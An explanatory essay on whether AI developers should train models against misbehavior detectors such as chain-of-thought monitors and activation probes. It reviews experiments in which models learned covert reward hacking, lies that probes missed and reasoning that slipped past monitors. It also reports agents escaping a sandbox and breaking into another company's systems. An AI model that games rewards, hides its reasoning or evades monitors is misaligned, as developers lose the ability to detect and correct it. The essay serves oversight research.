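The benefit of adding a second detector depends on whether it misses the same cheating as the first. Suppose the second detector flags 45% of covert cheating, 90% of overt cheating and 2% of honest work, independently of the first. Together they flag about half of covert cheating and 4% of honest work, and 97% of answers end up honest. If the second detector flagged only cheating that the first had caught, adding it would change nothing.

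*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports a comment by Josh Levy that applies this idea to OpenAI's experiment on cheating in code. OpenAI had shown the monitor only the model's reasoning, without its tool calls or code changes, to study the effect of pressure on the reasoning alone. Levy argues that this made concealment the easiest option, and that a monitor with access to everything might have made it easier for the model to solve the tasks honestly. The essay also describes experiments at Anthropic in which a model trained against a single monitor used its reasoning to get past that monitor. When researchers trained the model against an output monitor and a reasoning monitor together, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed without alerting the reasoning monitor.

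Those experiments explicitly rewarded the model for inserting hidden flaws, which makes its failure to learn more impressive. But they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far less capable than current models. A reasoning monitor also can't contribute much when there is little reasoning to read, as sometimes happens with GPT-6 Astra. And developers who train on every view of the model have no untouched view left to check the result.

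The Alignment Research Center considers a physical version of the same idea, in which people install many redundant sensors and study how someone could compromise them. Other AI systems could help. The sensors would only have to provide enough evidence to judge whether a set of observations might result from tampering, not establish what had happened, and people could reject anything suspicious.

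The Center has two main worries about relying on this. First, a model might treat a "sensor reading" as whatever ends up in a data center, so changing the stored record would count as success, however good the sensors were. Second, the Center is frightened of depending on a world where the most capable systems would tamper with the sensors if they could, and only the balance of physical power stops them. If people kept improving the sensors one flaw at a time, the systems could work well for a long time and then fail abruptly.

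A less demanding goal is to make sensors too robust to defeat by accident. A system that chose its actions at random would then almost never tamper successfully, and developers could concentrate on detecting deliberate attempts. For a misbehavior detector, this would mean making covert cheating so rare at the start of training that there would seldom be an example to reinforce. Training could still reach covert cheating in small steps if partly hidden cheats also earned more reward.

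### Scoring with a frozen copy of the model

If a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the model can lower the probe's score by changing those activations without behaving any better. When Prasad and colleagues trained a model to correct its own factual errors, they kept such changes from affecting the score by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model.

A probe first flagged claims likely to be false. The policy then had to write a short passage maintaining, retracting or correcting each flagged claim. One probe, trained on about 489,000 graded examples, scored corrections, and another, trained on about 138,000, scored retractions. These probes were more complex than linear probes because they could weight some tokens more heavily than others.

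Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, judged the policy's results after 360 training steps. Among flagged claims that were actually false, the policy fixed 17%, up from 4%, and properly retracted 36%, up from 13%. These figures are averages over three random seeds, with one attempt per claim. If the policy had learned only to get better scores from the probes, an outside judge probably wouldn't have found this much improvement. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so the judge and the probes may share some errors.

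Of the 58% reduction in hallucinations, only 10 percentage points came from the policy making fewer errors. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model more accurate in what followed. The corrections themselves contributed the other 13.

The reward probes also still worked after the training. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 replies, and the success rates were essentially the same whether the probes ran on the trained policy's activations or the frozen copy's. One would expect this if training had put little pressure on the activations. The method is also cheap enough to appeal to developers. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

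It isn't clear how much of the success came from freezing the copy, because the training also used a KL penalty and a language model to check that each reply was readable, stayed on topic and identified a specific error. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case the policy could learn the intended behavior more easily than it could evade the probe, but they consider it plausible that further optimization would change that.

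Their results already include an unwanted side effect. The first probe wrongly flagged, on average, a little more than one true claim per answer. The original model maintained about 37% of these claims. The trained policy maintained none, because maintaining a claim always earned zero reward, even when the claim was true.

The policy can still learn to write text that misleads the detector. The lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiments also read the original model's activations, yet policies learned to tell lies that it missed. The detector influenced their training only indirectly, through a reward model fitted to ratings it had affected. An undetected lie earned these policies twice as much reward as the truth, whereas Prasad and colleagues gave no separate reward for making false claims.

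Freezing the copy also gives up one of the main advantages of a probe, which is access to information the policy doesn't write down. A frozen copy processes only the text, so two policies that write the same sentence get the same score, even if one of them internally represents the sentence as false. The frozen copy can grade text with little compute, using the knowledge stored in the model, but it is a poor way to find out why the policy wrote that text.

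If the reward for a model's reasoning didn't conflict with the reward for the outcome, the model would have no incentive to hide its reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that reasoning would become easier to monitor if the two rewards supported each other. Before penalizing signs of cheating, developers would therefore need to fix the task so that cheating no longer earns a higher outcome reward.

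### Training desires without training beliefs

Byrnes wants a detector that reads a system's internal state without training altering that state. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he bases this idea on human compassion. People feel good when they believe a friend is happy, even if they can't see or hear any sign of it. He infers that the brain's reward system must respond to activity inside a learned model of the world, so the reward system is a kind of detector in the training loop.

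He explains why this doesn't ruin the detector by separating beliefs from desires. As a simplification, he treats the desirability of a plan as a weighted sum

v · b

where b is the activity that represents the plan and its expected results, and v is a list of learned weights. The reward updates v, while b changes only through learning to predict the world. Since the detector reads b, no update based on its score directly changes what it reads. In Byrnes's words, "The loop doesn't close."

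Training could still reinforce a deceptive plan that the detector already misses, as in the worked example, where the detector never changes. A frozen copy has the same weakness. Byrnes's detector would at least read the system's beliefs, so it could distinguish two plans that lead to the same text for different reasons.

Byrnes says that the brain's version is not very robust, even in people, in reply to a commenter who suspects that robustness is why it works. People can learn to direct their attention so that they avoid an unpleasant emotional reaction while still understanding that someone is angry with them. An AI system that learned to do the same would know that its plan was harmful without the detector ever responding.

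It's also unclear how to build the division into a language model. One commenter suggests gradient routing, which restricts certain updates to chosen parts of a network. Rewards based on a detector would then update only the weights responsible for desires. But the commenter doesn't know whether such weights exist, or whether developers could create them without making the model worse. Another commenter doubts that even the brain has this arrangement for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states. Byrnes calls his proposal a research direction that isn't obviously doomed, and he is open to the possibility that it won't work at all.

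### Which properties have experimental support

The evidence is strongest for catching covert misbehavior, because Cundy and Gleave varied the catch rate while keeping the rest of the training fixed. They showed that a good enough detector can coincide with honest policies, at least in models of the size they tested. Combining monitors also worked in an experiment, though on an older model. Freezing the copy worked as part of a larger system, but nobody has isolated its contribution.

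The case for a detector that reads the features a model needs in order to misbehave rests mainly on argument, because the erasure experiments measured how much models depend on certain features without training the models against a detector. Byrnes bases his proposal for AI systems on an analogy with the brain.

Even the successful experiments with lie detectors and frozen copies tested a fairly easy case. Cundy and Gleave's policies always had the truthful answer in their prompt, and Prasad and colleagues' policy could always retract a claim it didn't know how to correct. Earning reward honestly is much harder on tasks that a model often fails, so a detector that was good enough in these experiments might not be for those tasks.

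## What a low detector score is worth after training

A low score after training is evidence of good behavior only if a misbehaving model would probably have scored higher. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

The odds are the chance that a model is aligned divided by the chance that it isn't. The likelihood ratio is the chance that an aligned model passes the test divided by the chance that a misaligned one does. If aligned models pass nine times as often as misaligned ones, a pass multiplies the odds by nine. If both kinds always pass, the ratio is 1 and the developer learns nothing from a pass. Training on a test can change the likelihood ratio, the odds before the test, or both.

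### Discarding failures and training on the test

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses the work of Matt MacDermott, who used a simple example in 2025 to argue that testing a finished model is very different from training on the test. In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only one in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. However, a small change to the weights would let any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while staying misaligned.

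Suppose the developer saves the test for the end of training, discards any model that fails and tries another idea at random. Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs five to six attempts on average to get a passing model.

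If the developer adds a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test, MacDermott thinks the chance of alignment would probably stay near 10%. Models that would have been misaligned and failed would now be misaligned and pass, so the likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to about 1. He admits that this half of the argument isn't strictly mathematical, unlike the 50% figure, which follows from the assumptions, because nobody can be sure what path training would take.

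He compares the two methods to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. If you stop strangers in the street, you will probably find a real French speaker. But if you put the sentence on a poster and offer a million pounds for a translation, most of the people who respond will have just looked up the answer.

The 50% figure assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. A commenter objected that they are probably correlated, since alignment may be easy enough for many ideas to work or so hard that almost none do. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does, and that the test's errors are independent from one model to the next. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance. If five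 fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has a chance of about 1 in 59,000. Real ideas presumably fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, so a developer who reports that a model passed should also report how many failed before it.

MacDermott accepts that a weak test doesn't help much. If only 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. He also accepts that developers don't pick ideas at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually look for the highest score instead of stopping at the first pass. This optimizes against the test to some extent, but he points out that machine learning researchers choose between models this way all the time, and that the models overfit the data used for choosing much less than the data used for training.

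### When training on the test can pay

A published reply to MacDermott accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion that developers should never train on a test, because training may increase the share of aligned models even if it weakens the test. In MacDermott's example, 10% of models are aligned before this training, and the test has a likelihood ratio of 9. If training makes the test worthless, the ratio falls to 1, and training is worthwhile if it raises the aligned share above 50%. If the ratio falls only to 3, a share above 25% is enough.

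Training against a test could produce a model with good values even if the test is useless by the end, provided the test is harder to get around early in training than late. A weak model may be unable to fake the right answers, so a penalty at that stage could push it toward good values that last. By the end of training, the model might be capable of faking the answers but not try to, because it kept those values. The reply includes no experiment showing that this happens.

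It also questions whether training will make a small change to the weights just because that change would get past the test. Training also depends on the rest of the objective. If the change raises the loss elsewhere by 10 units and only avoids a 1-unit penalty for failing the test, it increases the total loss, so training won't favor it.

In the reply's example, each training run costs $10 billion, and few organizations could afford to discard five of them. A developer who can afford only one run should care mostly about how likely that run is to produce an aligned model. For a developer who can afford several, the reply recommends using a good test on trial runs to identify bad training ideas, then dropping them.

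Training can even push the likelihood ratio below 1. Suppose a test counts the mistakes a model admits to, and a low count passes. Aligned models might pass only 70% of the time because they admit small mistakes, while misaligned models that admit nothing pass 95% of the time. A pass would then lower the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to less than 8%.

The example with honest work, overt cheating and covert cheating shows how the two factors combine. Here the question is whether a single answer is honest, and an answer passes if the detector doesn't flag it.

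| Training | Answers flagged | Honest answers | Likelihood ratio of no flag | Honest share of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 60% | 8.2 | 92% |
| Honest work succeeds 50% of the time, no penalty | 87% | 1% | 8.2 | 8% |
| Honest work succeeds 50% of the time, penalty | 7% | 47% | 1.1 | 49% |
| Honest work succeeds 90% of the time, no penalty | 57% | 36% | 8.2 | 82% |
| Honest work succeeds 90% of the time, penalty | 2% | 98% | 1.1 | 98% |

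A developer who looked only at flags would call both runs with the penalty a success, although the model cheats in 53% of answers on the harder tasks and 2% on the easier ones. After either run, the lack of a flag provides almost no evidence that an answer is honest. Unflagged answers on the easier tasks can be trusted only because nearly all answers to those tasks are honest.

The table shows that unflagged answers are more trustworthy after training with the penalty than without it on both kinds of task, which supports the reply to MacDermott. But the developer needs some other way to find out how honest the model is. Checking 100 randomly chosen answers by hand would turn up about 53 cheats in one case and 2 in the other, if people can recognize covert cheating when they look closely.

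### Equal scores with very different amounts of cheating

An experiment by Zhou and Tao produced this kind of ambiguity in real training runs. They trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to write short Python programs. They showed the model one test for each problem and rewarded it for passing. Two hidden tests checked whether the program worked more generally. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

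The researchers compared three monitors. One was a linear probe on the model's activations. The other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer. Both cut the reasoning off partway, sampled four answers from that point with a frozen copy of the current policy, and counted how many matched the model's final answer. One did this at five points in the reasoning, and the other only at the 25% mark. Settling early is suspicious in these tasks because the most common cheat, writing a program that returns the result the visible test expects, takes no thought.

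Before using a monitor in training, Zhou and Tao tested it on 256 answers, half of them hacks, from a model trained without monitoring. A monitor needed an AUROC of at least 0.65 to qualify. They excluded a fourth monitor, a language model that judged how suspicious each answer looked, because it scored 0.505. They then ran training three times with each of the others, changing only the random seed, and examined 128 answers from the end of each run.

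| Monitor used in training | AUROC before training | Typical score after training | Hacks in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98% |
| Probe | 0.775 | about 0.000000001 | 95%, 96%, 97% |
| Early answer, five points | 0.751 | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Early answer, one point | 0.732 | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |

In all six runs with the early-answer monitors, the median score ended at exactly zero, while the share of hacks ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. The average scores were no more helpful. With the one-point monitor, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two. The hidden tests did separate the runs. Of the programs that passed the visible test, 70% to 79% also passed the hidden tests in the three runs with less hacking, compared with at most 3% in the other three.

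This result comes partly from the penalty's design. The penalty compared each answer only with other answers to the same problem, so it always pushed scores down, with no absolute level to aim for. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that this made a score near zero easy to reach. The design doesn't explain why runs with the same median score contained such different amounts of hacking.

The probe failed because training read it at a different position from the one where Zhou and Tao had validated it. They had validated it at the end of the model's program. During training, the software first added a short exchange about whether the model had responded truthfully, then read the probe at the end of that exchange. The score there was close to zero from the first recorded step, whether or not the model was cheating. A score that low leaves almost no gradient, and a penalty that is nearly the same for every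 answer can't favor one answer over another. The probe runs were therefore close to training with no monitor, and they don't show whether a working probe would have stayed accurate. A developer could catch this mistake by checking, before training starts, that the score separates honest answers from cheating at the position where training will read it.

If the three probe runs count as unmonitored, all four unmonitored runs ended in heavy hacking, compared with three of the six runs with early-answer monitors. Those monitors may have done some good, but a split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in six even if they had no effect. Zhou and Tao say three runs per monitor are enough to show that both outcomes can occur with the same score, but not how often. They also used a very weak KL penalty, a setting in which *The Obfuscation Atlas* had often found hacking and evasion. The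 runs with less hacking still contained some, and it might have increased if training had continued past 120 steps.

### One probe as a selector and as a reward

If MacDermott's argument is right, a detector can be useful for choosing between answers and harmful as a training target. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) tested both uses with the same probe. The paper is a project report for a Stanford course, its main experiments used a model with only half a billion weights, and the probe detected correct answers rather than misbehavior. The comparison is still useful because a simple program could check whether each answer was correct.

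The model solved arithmetic puzzles that required combining three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted a linear probe to the model's activations at the end of its reasoning, which separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98. When they sampled 16 answers to each puzzle and kept the one with the highest probe score, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. When they accepted answers only for the half of the puzzles where the probe was most confident, accuracy was 98%.

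They then made the probe's score the only reward in reinforcement learning. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the score from the checking program fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Both scores looked fine for the first 20 steps, much like the start of the over-optimization curves that Gao and colleagues measured. In the final test, the model's first answer was correct 23.6% of the time, down from 55.0% before this training. The report's abstract gives the loss as 25 points, which matches the fall in the checking program's score during training. In a second run, which started from a less trained model, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

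Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to features that accompanied correct answers when they fitted the probe. Training made these features appear in every answer, right or wrong, so nearly every answer passed the probe. By Bayes' rule, a pass was then no longer evidence that the answer was right.

The training never differentiated through the probe, so the collapse didn't require gradients from it. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda left open how much harder a probe is to break when the model gets only a reward. Breaking the probe in this small model took fewer than 100 steps. But the reward was only the probe's score and the KL penalty was weak, so all the training pressure fell on the probe.

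Selection was an easier test of the probe than training. Choosing the best of 16 answers can go wrong only if an ordinary sample happens to fool the probe, whereas training can make such answers common. Selection also raised accuracy by 8.6 points in a model three times the size, but Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't repeat the reward experiment there.

They also tried two compromises. In one, they multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's score, which is at most 0.1 for a wrong answer. The model could never gain much reward by fooling the probe, and its performance didn't collapse. In the other, the probe picked four of every eight answers for training, and the checking program supplied the reward. Accuracy was 2.8 and 1.5 points higher than with ordinary training, though neither gain was statistically reliable when they counted one answer per puzzle. Still, the model's replies came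 to contain about half as many separate answers, so using a detector to select answers isn't neutral when the model trains on those answers.

Both compromises relied on a program that always gave the right answer, and a developer with such a program for misbehavior would hardly need a detector.

### The dispute over held-out detectors

If a detector loses much of its value as evidence once developers train on it, they have a reason to keep at least one detector out of training. Zvi Mowshowitz bases his rule against training on interpretability (tools for reading a model's internals) on this reason. In a passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he warns that developers who break the rule will no longer be able to tell what the model is doing in the cases where they most need to know.

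Nanda's essay responds to people who apply this rule to research as well as to the training of leading models. One of his objections is that the rule protects something that may not be worth much yet. He writes, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its safety documentation, and he considers the uses described there experimental. In his view, nobody had shown that using model internals is important for safety, except to help catch misuse.

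He also thinks the damage depends on what developers train for. Using internals to teach a model to write tidier code, or to adapt better to a user's language and culture, would probably do little damage to lie detection. Preventing reward hacking this way might do more, because it could make deception in general harder to detect.

Finally, Nanda thought companies wouldn't adopt the technique soon because changing their training systems would be a lot of trouble. Commenters doubted this, and one estimated that the change would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that simply adding a probe's score to the reward would be "only fairly annoying". The dispute is therefore more urgent than his essay suggests. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes how Goodfire, the company whose plans had drawn much of the criticism, already uses a hallucination-detecting probe as a source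 of reward.

The best answer to Nanda came from a commenter who argued that the case for the rule had always been about held-out detectors. Developers who train only on behavior can still check the model's reasoning and activations, but those who train on the activations have nothing deeper to check. This also answers Nanda's question of why training on outputs should be acceptable when training on internals isn't.

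Nanda replied that there are many ways to detect misbehavior from a model's internals. If training breaks linear probes, nonlinear ones might still work. If it breaks every probe, researchers could still try activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept may also keep working when a probe for another fails.

His reply is reasonable, but a second detector helps little if it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose the held-out detector is as accurate as the test in MacDermott's example, where a pass raised the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%. If misaligned models that learned to get past the first detector also get past the held-out one 60% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 14%. Zhou and Tao cite two 2025 studies in which evasion carried over to probes not used in training. A second linear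 probe is therefore a weak check on the first, and a hidden test of the program's behavior, like the one in Zhou and Tao's experiment, is much better.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using some detectors for training and others for evaluation. That seems more practical than banning training against detectors or allowing it everywhere, but it requires developers to know which detectors fail on the same cases. They would also have to resist moving an evaluation detector into training when it finds a problem.

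### What AI companies do

OpenAI has put the dividing line between the model's output and its reasoning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 28, 2026) argues that developers of the most capable models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

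According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that graders penalize attempts to exploit a task but never see the model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend that developers track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set thresholds for stopping a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

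Hiding a model's reasoning from graders only partly preserves it as a check, because pressure on the model's output can also change its reasoning. A blocking threshold works like the test in MacDermott's first strategy if the developer responds to a blocked run by starting again with a different method, but it works more like a training target if the developer keeps adjusting the same run until the score falls below the threshold.

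OpenAI also uses probes as monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which activation probes first check for suspicious patterns. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record. In September the system flagged a model within 15 minutes of it reaching the live internet.

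OpenAI also replayed the July activity in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them), more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. The September case is better evidence than this replay, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July and knew what kind of attack the replay would contain.

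Keeping a detector out of training also depends on the software working as the developer intended. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a critical post about Anthropic's training of its Claude models, reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error exposed far fewer episodes near the end of training for Opus 4.6. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. The post attributes the 8% figure to Anthropic's own risk update on Mythos, so the exposure isn't in dispute.

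The effect of the error is in dispute. One commenter quotes Anthropic as saying the error was confined to tasks involving computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The commenter argues that graders for such tasks would score only whether the model finished the job, so the reasoning couldn't have affected the reward. Another commenter replies that a grader may well give a lower score if it can see the model state a plan to cheat, even if the grader's instructions mention only the task. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this without seeing the graders.

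The post includes a guess that these accidents aren't the main reason Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Claude models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output, and they sometimes reason in the output, where graders are supposed to see it. The post also notes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety didn't rely much on readable reasoning. If a reasoning monitor flags nothing, that is weaker evidence of good behavior in these models than it would otherwise have been, but nobody knows how much weaker.

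The post argues that a few hours of work could have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, someone who reads exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing the problem. The earlier error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. An automatic check could cover many more episodes by changing only the reasoning in each finished episode and running the grader again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the reasoning is affecting it. OpenAI has also had accidents of this kind in some training runs for recent models, although the post praises it for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training.

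Outside assessors may soon be able to check such claims. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16, 2026. Apollo Research, one of the four, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it if they tried. Apollo will have access to training data and to versions of models saved during training, so it can look for causes as well as low scores. Goodfire, which trains on model internals in its own research, will use them at OpenAI to monitor training runs. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but objects that they won't have the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

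OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior, both during training and before release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a common standard under which companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

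Such a rule would give companies a strong reason to keep their models' reasoning readable, but it would also turn monitorability into a target. Companies usually measure monitorability by testing whether a monitor can spot known misbehavior. A company under pressure to pass could train its models to reveal that misbehavior in the tests without making them easier to monitor elsewhere. Assessors could guard against this by using tests the company has never seen.
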